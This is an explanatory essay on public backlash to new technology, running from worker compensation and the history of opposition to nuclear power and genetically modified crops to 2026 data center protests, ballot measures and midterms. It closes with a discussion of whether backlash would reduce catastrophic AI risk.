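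Taking money away also seems to have political effects. The British government cut many welfare benefits after 2010. In a 2019 paper, the economist Thiemo Fetzer found that support for the UK Independence Party then rose more in the districts and among the people most exposed to the cuts. He concluded that Remain could have won the Brexit referendum if the cuts had not happened. The districts that lost most had often been in decline for decades, but they shifted toward the party mainly after the cuts began.

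In *Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?*, Gingrich (2019) found that differences in how countries compensated workers had little effect on how those exposed to automation voted. She combined 20 rounds of an international survey with data on how countries had cushioned workers through early retirement, public services and labor regulation. Workers exposed to automation were more likely than others to vote for the mainstream left and also for right-wing populists. Where spending and regulation did matter, they were associated with more votes for both.

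These findings may be compatible. Margalit studied payments to people the government had recognized as victims of trade, and Fetzer studied people who lost benefits they already had. Gingrich compared countries whose programs were often decades old, and voters may take such programs for granted. Governments that expected trouble may also have spent more, which would make the spending look less effective than it was. Prompt aid to people with an obvious loss probably softens a backlash somewhat, but a large welfare state doesn't prevent one.

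### Why compensation often disappoints

Aid often comes too late. Even workers who qualified for Trade Adjustment Assistance often waited months or years after a layoff for help, and by then many had used up their savings or taken a worse job. Aid can also be hard to notice, as Canada's carbon dividend was, and voters may credit the wrong party for it.

Money also doesn't restore a person's status. Gingrich distinguishes losses of income, which move voters to the left, from losses of status, which move them toward the populist right. An early pension can replace most of a machinist's wage, but younger workers no longer ask him for advice. Gingrich therefore thinks that governments should try to create new winners, not just compensate the losers.

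People may also resent having no say in what they get. In the 1960s the meatpacking company Armour set up a fund for workers displaced by automation, and union representatives, managers and outside experts ran it together. They learned from early failures how to combine retraining with help moving to other towns. Leibenluft writes that funds like this didn't fully repair the damage but gave workers more control over what happened next. Spain's mining unions had a similar role.

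### Proposals for AI

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when somebody takes a new job at lower pay. From 2009, Trade Adjustment Assistance included a version for workers over 50 that paid up to $10,000. Hyman and two colleagues compared workers just above and just below the age limit. Those eligible for the insurance were more likely to be working over the next two years, and they earned $18,000 more over four years. The government got back more than it spent. But wage insurance helps only if there are other jobs to take, and $10,000 would do little for a programmer whose salary fell from $150,000 to $60,000.

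The Century Foundation, an American think tank, earlier proposed extending trade assistance to workers who lose jobs to technology, using an official list of affected occupations. Leibenluft prefers to improve benefits for everyone who loses a job, with some extra help for those AI hits hardest. He points out that it would be perverse to treat a well-paid worker replaced by AI more generously than a cleaner laid off for another reason. A universal program would also spare officials from deciding whether AI had caused a layoff. But it would miss many of the people AI seems to have hurt so far. Companies that adopted AI coding assistants mostly hired fewer junior programmers instead of firing anyone, and someone who never got a first job wouldn't qualify for these benefits.

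Other proposals would share AI's profits more widely. Leibenluft suggests financing aid with taxes on those who profit most from AI. Alternatively, a government fund could hold shares in AI companies and pay everyone a dividend, much as Alaska pays residents from its oil fund. To pay each of roughly 270 million American adults $1,000 a year, a fund that distributed 4% of its value annually would need about $6.8 trillion. Norway's oil fund, the largest in the world, has roughly $2 trillion after three decades of saving. If people instead held the shares in their own names, a later government would at least find them harder to take back than a benefit.

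A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Paying every US adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, well over half of what the federal government now collects. The government could afford this only if AI greatly increased taxable income or if the payment replaced other programs.

Politicians have said little about compensation. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) analyzed 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, using a language model whose coding they checked against human judgments. They found 5,317 speeches that connected AI with work. Of the policy responses in those speeches, 55.2% concerned encouraging or investing in AI, 21.8% regulating or restricting it, 20.6% training, and only 2.3% compensation. Almost two-thirds of the compensation proposals were for income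 support, and the rest were for shorter working hours. They counted robot taxes as regulation, so the 2.3% leaves out some plans to share the gains from AI. They suggest that too few people have lost work to AI so far to form a constituency that demands compensation.

Waiting for such a constituency could do harm if jobs disappear quickly. The American government can pay people fast when it doesn't need to ask why they lost their income. In 2020 the first pandemic relief payments reached bank accounts about two weeks after the president signed the law. State offices had to check each claim for unemployment benefits, and many people waited months. A basic income or a one-time check could go out within weeks if Congress agreed to borrow the money. Wage insurance would pay nothing until people found new work, and a public fund would take years to build unless the government acquired a large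 stake in AI companies at the start.

Getting Congress to agree would probably take the longest. The pandemic hit nearly everyone in the same month, whereas AI may eliminate jobs one occupation at a time, as imports did. Congress could avoid the delay by passing a law in advance that raised benefits automatically as losses grew. It tried something similar in 1974, creating a trust fund for Trade Adjustment Assistance that was supposed to grow with imports. The government never put the fund into operation.

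## How public opposition stopped nuclear power and genetically modified crops

People who dislike a change may try to stop it instead of asking for compensation. In many countries, opponents halted nuclear power or genetically modified crops. Few of them had lost a job or income. Most feared accidents, radioactive waste or unsafe food, and compensation does little to calm such fears.

### How opponents fought reactors

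In early 1975 a few hundred people occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, a village in southwestern Germany. Police cleared the site, but within days several thousand people reoccupied it and stayed for most of the year, according to Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*. The state government agreed to negotiate, and the utility never built the plant.

Lawsuits delayed many reactors but stopped very few. In 1977 German courts suspended work on four. At one, Brokdorf, the judges asked how they could identify the public interest when politicians disagreed about it. Licensing officials then began checking every objection that a court might accept, so permits took much longer. Only one German plant, Mülheim-Kärlich, closed because of a lawsuit, and it had run only briefly. But Kolb cites an estimate that court-ordered delays and new safety rules more than doubled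 the cost of German nuclear electricity, from 6.1 to 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour.

Austria had already finished its first reactor, at Zwentendorf, when voters rejected it in November 1978 by 50.47% to 49.53%. The governing Social Democrats had called the referendum expecting to win. Most leaders of the conservative opposition urged people to vote no, and if they hadn't, the reactor would very likely have opened. In Italy, large majorities voted in November 1987 for three proposals that made reactors harder to build. The government shut the last plants by 1990, although the proposals didn't require it to close any.

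The Italian vote came a year and a half after the explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The accident had very different effects in different countries. Koopmans and Duyvendak found in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* that protest surged in West Germany, where 80,000 people had demonstrated against a nuclear reprocessing plant less than a month before the accident. The autumn after the accident, the Social Democrats called for an end to nuclear power within ten years. In France, all the major parties continued to support nuclear power and protest barely grew. The Dutch government postponed its decision on new reactors until after an election, and only a few dozen people came to the rallies that followed.

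Germany's Social Democrats came to power in 1998 in coalition with the Greens, a party that had grown out of the antinuclear movement. The coalition banned new reactors and negotiated a gradual closure of the existing ones. Angela Merkel's center-right government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, but changed course after the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011. About 250,000 Germans protested in the following days and weeks (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*). The government closed eight of the country's seventeen reactors that year, and the last three shut down in April 2023.

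### Why similar movements had different results

Herbert Kitschelt compared the movements in Sweden, the United States, France and West Germany in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986). They had similar goals and faced similar alliances of industry and officials, so he looked for an explanation in each country's political system. He asked how easily outsiders could influence decisions and how well the government could carry decisions out. Honda (1997), in *Political Process Approach*, summarizes his classification, shown here with what happened in each country:

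| Country | Open to outsiders | Able to carry out decisions | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes | Yes | After a 1980 referendum, parliament planned to close all reactors by 2010 |
| United States | Yes | No | Opponents used hearings and lawsuits, and many projects stalled |
| France | No | Yes | Opponents occupied sites, but the government built most of its planned reactors |
| West Germany | No | No | Opponents occupied sites and sued, and the program stalled |

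France had one of the strongest anti-nuclear movements. In July 1977, 40,000 to 60,000 people marched against a reactor at Malville, and the protest turned into a battle with the police, but the government did not change its plans. French courts gave opponents little help because they could usually review only whether officials had followed the licensing procedure. Dependence on imported energy can't fully explain why France persisted. According to Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe*, France imported 75% of its energy, but West Germany imported 58% and its program still stalled.

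Other researchers accept much of this but dispute the details. In *The Political Opportunity Structure of New Social Movements*, Kriesi rates West Germany as fairly open because of its federal system and strong courts. He argues that a weak state lets opponents block what they dislike but can rarely deliver the new policies they want. Honda objects that fixed institutions can't explain why a movement grows or changes tactics. They also can't explain why Sweden, which was supposedly good at carrying out its decisions, still had six reactors running long after 2010.

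Kolb tested the theory on 18 countries by calculating what share of each country's planned and existing reactors was never built or was abandoned before Chernobyl. Open institutions made a difference only in the 14 countries that had already started building. Disagreement among political leaders predicted the opponents' success more reliably, and the strength of their movement was not a significant predictor. Opponents did best in Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, where they only had to prevent the first reactor. Denmark's prime minister backed away from nuclear power in 1976 after seeing strong opposition in polls. The test's main weakness is that it also counts reactors that utilities canceled because they no longer needed the electricity.

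### Whether opponents stopped American reactors

American utilities had nearly stopped ordering nuclear reactors before the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which many people think ended the industry's growth. The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* reports that utilities ordered 42 reactors in 1973, 28 in 1974, four in 1975 and two in 1978. The largest American site occupation, at Seabrook in New Hampshire, came in 1977, so neither the accident nor mass protest could have started the collapse in orders.

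Weak demand and rising costs explain the decline of the U.S. nuclear industry better than the 1979 Three Mile Island accident does. Jonathan Koomey and Nate Hultman (2011) note that electricity use grew by about 7% a year until the 1973 oil shock, then by around 3%. Utilities normally kept 15–20% more capacity than they needed at peak times, but by 1975 they had 35% more. About 40% of all canceled reactors were canceled before 1979. Utilities had also underestimated the cost of reactors. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017), they ordered 70 gigawatts of reactors, roughly 70 large units, before the first full-scale ones were running.

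Opponents were still partly responsible, because they helped raise costs. A 1971 lawsuit forced the government to review reactors' environmental effects more thoroughly, and safety rules tightened throughout the decade. Power Magazine reports that a Virginia utility cited labor problems, environmentalists' interventions and stricter regulation when it canceled two reactors at Surry in 1977. Demand had also fallen. Opposition probably made a recovery harder in the United States without causing the original collapse. It had much more influence on the outcome in Austria, Denmark and Italy.

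### Europe's freeze on modified crops

American soybeans modified to survive a weedkiller reached Europe in late 1996. Earlier that year, the British government had admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef, after years of saying beef was safe. So when officials said modified food was safe, many Europeans didn't believe them.

Supermarkets reacted faster than governments. Two British chains had been selling a labeled paste made from genetically modified tomatoes since 1996, and it sold well because it was cheaper than ordinary paste. In August 1998 a scientist said on television that modified potatoes had harmed rats. By the time the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, judged the work flawed, the big chains were removing modified ingredients from their own brands because they had little reason to defend ingredients that saved farmers money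 but worried customers.

The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between October 1998 and May 2004. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labeling and tracing modified food. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals and that six member countries had banned approved products without proper risk assessments. The panel did not rule on whether the crops were safe.

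The ruling had little effect on what European farmers grow. Since 2015, EU countries have been able to ban cultivation without claiming that a crop is dangerous, and more than half have done so. European farmers grow only one modified crop, an insect-resistant corn, mostly in Spain. But they feed their animals large amounts of imported modified soy, and the meat needs no label. The opposition was therefore most effective against products that shoppers could identify as modified.

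In the United States, more than 90% of the corn, soybeans and cotton that farmers plant is genetically modified. Regulators decided in 1992 to treat most modified food like any other, and labels became compulsory only in 2022. In Brazil, a court blocked modified soybeans in 1998, but farmers planted seeds smuggled from Argentina because the modified crop made weeding cheaper. The government gave in and legalized modified soybeans permanently in 2005. Buyers helped keep some modified crops off the market in the Americas too. Monsanto stopped selling modified potatoes in 2001 after McDonald's and other big customers avoided them. It dropped modified wheat in 2004, when farmers feared losing export markets.

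### Golden Rice

Golden Rice was meant to help poor children, which made it harder to oppose than a crop that mainly helped farmers. The plant scientists Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced it in 2000. It contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many young children in poor countries. Greenpeace campaigned against the rice, arguing that a varied diet and vitamin supplements were better solutions. In 2013, protesters tore up a trial field in the Philippines. In 2021, the Philippine government allowed farmers to grow the rice, but an appeals court revoked the permit in April 2024 because it considered the rice's safety too uncertain.

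The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life in a decade because of the delay in introducing Golden Rice. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover replied that opponents had caused little of the delay, because the first version contained too little beta-carotene and a later one produced poor harvests. Their argument is strong for the early years but not for the Philippines after 2021, where a court stopped the rice after regulators had approved it and farmers had begun to grow it.

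### What Germany's nuclear exit cost

Jarvis and colleagues estimated the cost of closing Germany's reactors by training a computer model on hourly data about demand, fuel prices, weather and power plants. The model predicted how much each plant would have produced with and without the closures. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. In the 2020 version of the study, they estimated the cost at $12 billion a year, with more than 70% of it from deaths caused by air pollution. The Washington Examiner reported that an earlier draft estimated 1,100 extra deaths a year. In the published version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), they lowered the total cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year.

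Other estimates vary widely. The preprint *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* estimates that the phase-out has caused 5,800 avoidable deaths and 230 million tons of greenhouse gas emissions since 2011. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by WePlanet, a group that campaigns for nuclear power, estimates 24,000 deaths and 950 million tons. All these figures depend on assumptions about which plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open.

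Supporters of the exit say the reactors could have caused a disaster and that Germany still has no permanent store for their waste. Jarvis and his co-authors reply that even the highest estimates of these risks come to far less than the cost of the pollution. Supporters also argue that the movement against nuclear power helped build Germany's wind and solar industries, but Deschenes (2022) writes in *Out of phase* that the closures increased coal burning even after accounting for faster investment in renewables. Their argument that the government could have closed coal plants faster is fair, since keeping coal was a separate choice.

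He also suggests that the exit was popular, with 81% support in a 2015 survey, because people can easily picture a nuclear accident but can't trace a particular death to a particular coal plant. Opinion had changed by April 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up energy prices. In a poll for the broadcaster ARD that month, 59% of Germans said that closing the last reactors was wrong.

### How far the bans have been reversed

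Data centers have helped revive interest in nuclear power. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. Its owner closed the reactor in 2019 because it was losing money and now plans to restart it. Google made a similar deal in 2025 for a closed reactor in Iowa. Slower growth in electricity demand did much to end the reactor orders of the 1970s, so it makes sense that faster growth is bringing reactors back. But reopening an old reactor is much quicker than building a new one. The last two built in the United States, at Vogtle in Georgia, were finished seven years late and cost more than $30 billion.

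Belgium's parliament repealed its nuclear phase-out in 2025, and Italy's government approved a bill to allow new reactors. Germany has reopened none of its reactors and is dismantling them, and Austria still bans nuclear power.

Europe has moved further toward allowing gene-edited crops. Gene editing usually makes small changes to a plant's own genes instead of adding genes from another species. The EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that gene-edited plants had to meet the same rules as older kinds of modified crops. In December 2025, negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament agreed to exempt plants with changes that ordinary breeding could also have produced. The strict rules for older kinds of modified crops remain.

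### Whether AI could be stopped in the same way

Reactors are easy to stop partly because they are large, stay in one place and need many permits. Modified crops weren't tied to large sites, but opponents could still block them because they needed official approval and space on supermarket shelves. The most capable AI systems need huge data centers, which opponents can fight in much the same way as reactors (see the next section). But a nuclear plant has to be connected to the grid it supplies, while a company can train a model in Texas and sell it in Vermont, so stopping one data center may only move the work elsewhere.

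Only a few companies develop frontier AI, just as only a few built reactors or sold modified seeds. Opponents can pressure those companies, and governments can regulate them. But some companies have released powerful models that anyone can download, and nobody can recall the copies. Brazil couldn't keep smuggled modified soybeans out of its fields, and computer files are much easier to smuggle than seed.

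Countries that gave up nuclear power could burn coal or gas or import electricity, and food companies could buy soybeans that weren't genetically modified. Many uses of AI also have a substitute, because people can still do most of the work that AI does, though often more slowly or at a higher cost. But a company or an army that gave up AI could fall behind rivals that used it, whereas Austria lost little by giving up nuclear power while its neighbors kept their reactors.

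Nuclear electricity is the same as any other electricity to its users, and weedkiller-resistant soybeans gave shoppers no benefit they could notice. Europeans readily accepted insulin made by modified bacteria, because diabetics could see why they needed it. Many voters use chatbots and would notice if they lost them, but they would miss AI much less where they never chose to use it, such as in software that screens job applicants.

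Opponents of nuclear power were also most successful before a country had built its first reactor. AI is well past that stage, since many businesses already depend on it. Opponents of AI could more easily stop uses that are not yet common, such as driverless trucks, than take chatbots away from people who rely on them.

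## Opposition to data centers and whether it is slowing AI

Opponents of AI have concentrated on data centers because towns can block their construction, while Americans have no direct vote on whether a company like OpenAI trains or releases a new model. A data center needs suitable land, a connection to the power grid, water for cooling, environmental permits and usually a tax deal. Local people can contest each of these, as they once did with nuclear reactors.

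Many opponents of data centers have no particular objection to AI. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) lists the concerns of residents in Harwood, where Applied Digital got land rezoned for a huge data center: noise, water, air quality, electricity bills, traffic and the loss of small-town character. The opposition is large because it includes both people who fear AI and people who would fight any industrial site of that size. A developer that runs a quiet site and pays for its own power may satisfy some of them.

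The complaint that data centers raise electricity bills is partly right. The market monitor for PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Illinois, calculated in 2025 that data centers accounted for $9.3 billion of one year's payments to keep enough power plants available, well over half the total. But Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that between 2019 and 2024, prices tended to rise less in states where electricity demand grew, because more sales helped cover the fixed cost of the grid. Data centers probably raise bills mainly where the supply of power can't keep up with demand.

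### From a zoning hearing to a delay

A developer usually starts with an option to buy farmland and asks the town to rezone it for industry. The planning board holds a hearing, and then the council votes. If a New York board finds that a project might seriously harm the environment, the developer has to write a full impact statement and let the public comment on it. The planning board in Orangetown, north of New York City, made this finding about an expansion planned by the company DataBank after months of public outcry, RCBizJournal reports. The board did not reject the project, but DataBank can't build until the review is over.

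Residents can keep fighting a data center after a council approves it. In Clarksville, Arkansas, the council approved financing for a data center in July 2026, and opponents collected 425 signatures for each of two referendums on it. Elsewhere, opponents have sued or tried to remove the officials responsible. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026), a tracker kept by a lobbying firm, includes recall elections prompted by these disputes.

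A delay can end a project without anyone banning it. The option on the land may expire, the utility may give the site's place in line to another customer, or the intended tenant may find a building that is ready sooner.

### How the movement spread

New York's statewide data center moratorium, the first in the country, is an executive order, not a law. The legislature passed a bill for a one-year moratorium on June 4, by 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Hughes (2026) reports in *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* that Governor Kathy Hochul instead issued the order on July 14 because her office thought it would be quicker than settling the bill's details with legislators.

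The order pauses state environmental permits for data centers that can use at least 50 megawatts, roughly as much power as 40,000 homes use. It covers only applications that were still incomplete on July 14 and does not affect local permits, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond in *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*. DataBank's lawyer said the Orangetown site was too small for the order to apply. A governor can cancel an executive order without the legislature's approval. The bill would be harder to undo and would require developers to get at least a third of their energy from renewable sources, but it was still on its way to Hochul's desk on December 2, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026).

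Texas matters much more to the industry. In November 2025 its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, said he wanted the state to be an "epicenter of AI development". On August 3, 2026, he paused new connections of data centers to the Texas grid until the state had audited their use of power, water and tax breaks. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) reports that on September 21 Abbott also paused approval of their environmental permits. The second order covers companies that the first one missed, because a company with its own gas turbines doesn't need the grid but does need an air permit.

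Texas Gov. Abbott's August pause on data center approvals could delay about 300 large projects but left out many others, according to *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (KERA News, 2026). Policy watchers quoted in *Texas’ data center audit lacks specifics amid industry support* (Cobler, 2026) doubted that the audits would slow growth much, partly because the industry supported them so readily.

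The protests also crossed party lines. The first coordinated national day of protest, on July 18, was the idea of Humans First, a right-wing group whose chair, Amy Kremer, helped start the Tea Party movement against taxes and bailouts in 2009. Morales (2026) reports 142 protests in 42 states. Some were small. The New Republic's *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But* describes a few dozen people, many of them apparently not on the right, shouting "We want water, not AI!" in heavy rain in Kenilworth, New Jersey.

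Kremer predicted a revolt on the scale of the Tea Party, whose history is a reason not to dismiss small rallies. The economist Andreas Madestam and three colleagues compared places where it rained on the Tea Party's first big day of protest, in April 2009, with places where it stayed dry. Dry places had bigger rallies and gave Republicans more votes in the 2010 midterms. The rallies seem to have worked by recruiting people who kept organizing afterward.

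Opponents of data centers won an early victory in Europe. In December 2021 the council of Zeewolde, a Dutch town, approved a vast data center for Meta. A party that opposed it won the local election three months later, and Meta gave up the plan that summer. Rogers (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*, calls it one of the movement's clearest wins. Protesters have since marched on Meta's London offices over both data centers and unregulated AI.

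### The ballot measures of 2026

Seven in ten Americans oppose building an AI data center in their own community, according to a Gallup survey from May 2026. Local ballot results were even more lopsided. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*, counts the local measures of November 3 for Ballotpedia, a website that tracks elections. Voters passed 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers, including five complete bans and twelve partial ones, and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed data centers. Early reports put the number of wins for opponents at about two dozen, mainly because they left out the 13 defeats.

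Harwood was the exception, voting 325 to 105 against stricter reviews of large projects. Its mayor said this was not a simple vote on data centers, and the reviews would not have affected the data center already approved there.

*Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) reports that voters had taken the restrictive side on 46 of the 47 by November 13. On December 1, Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in bonds for its data center, according to *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (Platt, 2026), bringing the restrictive tally to 46 of 49. Clarksville voted only on the financing, not on whether to build, and construction was already under way. Hollis, Maine, votes on a 180-day moratorium on December 8, and Mandan, North Dakota, votes a week later on banning data centers of 25 megawatts or more.

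Measures tend to reach the ballot where a project has already angered people, and about half of November's were in Ohio, so these results don't show that 94% of American towns would reject a data center. Nine of the 41 measures were also non-binding. Gallup's seven in ten is a better guide to national opinion, though Gallup asked about a hypothetical data center that offered the town nothing in return.

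### Whether AI decided the midterms

Democrats won control of Congress and took the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa from Republicans. *Voters deliver "AI earthquake," rebuking tech and billionaires* (Curi, 2026) presents the result largely as a revolt against AI. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Abbott after promising to keep the moratorium until the state passed a law on data centers' effects on water, electricity, air and property rights. Clayton Tucker, the new Texas agriculture commissioner, said his pledge to fight data centers was critical to his victory.

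Campaigns thought data centers would move votes, and they spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned them. Democrats outspent Republicans on these ads by more than three to one, according to the Associated Press's *AI data centres took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). Leading the Future, a political group whose donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025 to oppose strict AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that the groups favoring faster AI struggled to turn their money into victories.

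Yet Democrats would probably have gained seats even if nobody had built a data center. The president's party lost House seats in 18 of the 20 midterms from 1946 to 2022. In October's AP-NORC survey, far more people named the cost of living or the war with Iran as important to their vote than named AI. The Associated Press also found that data centers were not among the top issues for most voters. Democrats gained members in 54 state legislative chambers across 33 states, which suggests a national cause. California's proposed wealth tax on billionaires was trailing the morning after the election, though a general revolt against tech billionaires should have helped it.

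Texas is a poor test because both candidates for governor supported a pause. Abbott stopped the permits six weeks before he lost. Voters may have thought he changed his mind too late, or they may have been voting on other issues.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) tries to isolate the effect of AI using the magazine's earlier ratings of every member of Congress on AI policy, from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster). Of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next morning, 13 were boosters, and Newsweek concluded that the strongest supporters of AI were the most likely to lose. But the tally leaves out the Republicans who won, and Newsweek doesn't say how many of the 220 House Republicans elected in 2024 were boosters. If 190 were, about 7% of both the boosters and the others lost, so supporting AI made no difference. If only 110 were, 12% of the boosters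 lost, compared with 2% of the others. Newsweek's scores do show that congressional Republicans lean toward data centers on average, so most of those who lost would probably have been supporters in any case.

Even a full tally would need to compare similar districts. Two of the defeated boosters, Mariannette Miller-Meeks of Iowa and Gabe Evans of Colorado, had won by less than one percentage point in 2024 and were likely to lose in any good year for Democrats. The Senate figures are even weaker. Newsweek counts two boosters among five defeated Republicans but reports this as 60% instead of 40%.

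A better test would compare precincts near a proposed data center with similar precincts farther away, as the study of Ontario's wind turbines did. Without such a test, the most plausible reading is that data centers helped Democrats by giving them a local example of rising costs. Voters angry about their electric bills could blame the president, the utility and a nearby data center at the same time.

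### How much building the opposition has stopped

Curi reports that nearly two-thirds of the data center capacity planned for 2028 could face delays. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, Texas accounts for 41% of new American capacity that year, followed by Ohio, Georgia and Arizona. The two-thirds figure seems to be the total planned for states where Democrats won, so it measures how much capacity could face new restrictions, not how much will be late. The governors-elect of Ohio and Georgia favor restrictions but have not settled on any. Most political analysts don't expect Democrats to block construction permanently. Most data centers due in 2027 are already under construction, so any slowdown would be hard to see before 2028.

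Opponents had stopped some projects well before the midterms. Developers canceled at least 25 in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as the year before, according to the news site Heatmap. Together these projects would have used 4.7 gigawatts, about as much as four or five large nuclear reactors produce. Delays are more common than cancellations. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, counted $18 billion of blocked projects and $46 billion of delayed ones between May 2024 and March 2025. Both counts probably overstate the loss, because developers often propose more sites than they mean to build, and some of these projects would have failed anyway. The same caution applies to the $10 billion estimate for paused projects in New York, from Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). Curi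 puts the value of the whole buildout at $10 trillion.

Opposition sometimes leads developers to move or change a project rather than cancel it. Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in October 2025 after residents objected, and a few months later the neighboring village of Mount Pleasant approved its plans for 15 more data centers. In August 2025 Tucson's council voted unanimously against annexing the site of a data center called Project Blue, which would have received city water if annexed. The developer kept the project there, outside the city, but switched to a cooling system that needs much less water.

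Companies are also building data centers abroad, partly for reasons unrelated to American protests. OpenAI and its partners announced a giant data center campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, before most of this opposition had formed. They wanted the Gulf's money and energy. But a long moratorium in Texas would make places like Abu Dhabi more attractive.

New rules on who pays for electricity will raise data centers' costs, but only slightly compared with the price of the chips. New Jersey passed a law in July that sets separate electricity rates for data centers, and Abbott told Texas regulators in June to make data centers pay the full cost of the grid equipment they need. If a one-gigawatt data center cost $50 billion to build and equip, spread over five years, and bought power at $60 per megawatt-hour, it would spend about $10 billion a year on the building and chips and about $0.5 billion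 on electricity. Doubling the price of power would raise its yearly cost by only about 5%. Companies can afford that more easily than a year in which they have nowhere to install $50 billion of equipment.

The federal government has done more to override state AI laws than to override local decisions about land. In 2025 the House voted to block most state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure by 99 to 1. In this year's campaign, Democrats attacked Republicans for the House vote. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he told officials drafting a national law not to override state rules on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. Trump has also opened federal land to data centers and ordered faster federal reviews, but neither step gives a company the right to build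 on farmland that a county refuses to rezone.

### Slower building and slower AI

Delaying two-thirds of new data center capacity reduces total capacity by much less than two-thirds. Suppose American data centers have 100 units of computing capacity at the end of 2027, and companies plan to add 50 more at an even pace during 2028. If two-thirds of the new capacity arrives six months late, about 17 units slip into 2029. The country then ends 2028 with 133 units instead of 150, a shortfall of 11%.

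Better methods could quickly make up for a shortfall of that size. Researchers working with Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, better methods would make up for an 11% shortfall in about six weeks. If no new data center opened in 2028, the shortfall would be a third, and making up for it would take about five months. These figures are rough, because the estimate is based on models released up to 2023 and because researchers need computers to discover better methods, so a long shortage would slow that work too.

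Frontier AI companies divide their computing power between serving customers, training models, and running experiments. A company in a close race will be reluctant to cut research first. It can instead raise prices, limit chatbot use, or outbid smaller firms for space in existing data centers. A moderate delay in construction would therefore probably affect customers and smaller developers before the most capable models. That would change if restrictions lasted several years and spread to most of the states with spare land and power, because companies would run out of other places to build in the United States.

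## Whether backlash would reduce or increase catastrophic AI risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Some people who worry about this risk welcome public anger about AI, while others think the anger will make a catastrophe more likely. Opposition to data centers could delay frontier AI by months rather than years, and even a long delay might not make people safer.

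### Why anger might help

In 2023 the psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that a moral backlash could slow AI more than the strictest regulation. He reasoned that people shun everyone connected with an activity they see as evil. Programmers would leave AI for work that doesn't shame their families, investors would avoid AI companies as some now avoid tobacco, and suppliers would stop renting them offices and computers. Stigma would also make bans easier to pass, as revulsion at poison gas did after the First World War. Miller expected job losses, AI pornography and violence committed with AI to set off the backlash. He took no position on whether a backlash would be good.

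Stigma has restrained some research across borders. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin babies, scientists around the world condemned him and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. But gene-edited babies offered nobody large profits or a military advantage. Tobacco companies, which do make large profits, still find staff and investors after decades of stigma. The researchers most sensitive to public disapproval may also be the most careful, and if they quit, they would leave the work to people who care less what others think.

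Other advocates expect less from public dislike of AI, but think it could slow AI companies down in three ways. Employees find it easier to speak out when they expect public approval. Companies make promises to win the public over, and critics can then hold them to those promises, as happened with oil companies and the climate. Politicians oppose AI to win easy votes, so companies have to prepare for hostile laws even if any particular bill fails.

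Something like the first two happened in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned of an existential threat from AI, according to Cerf's *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (2026). MPR News' *St. Thomas AI ethics expert* (2026) reports that by mid-month, after two AI researchers had publicly warned that AI could end humanity, the heads of top American AI companies were calling for a global slowdown. Public hostility to AI may have had little to do with these events, since researchers had resigned with similar warnings in 2024, when AI was a smaller political issue. A call for a global slowdown also doesn't commit a company to anything until its rivals agree. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a science-fiction term, and that the alarm harms both technology and young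 people. If he is right, there is little catastrophic risk for a backlash to reduce.

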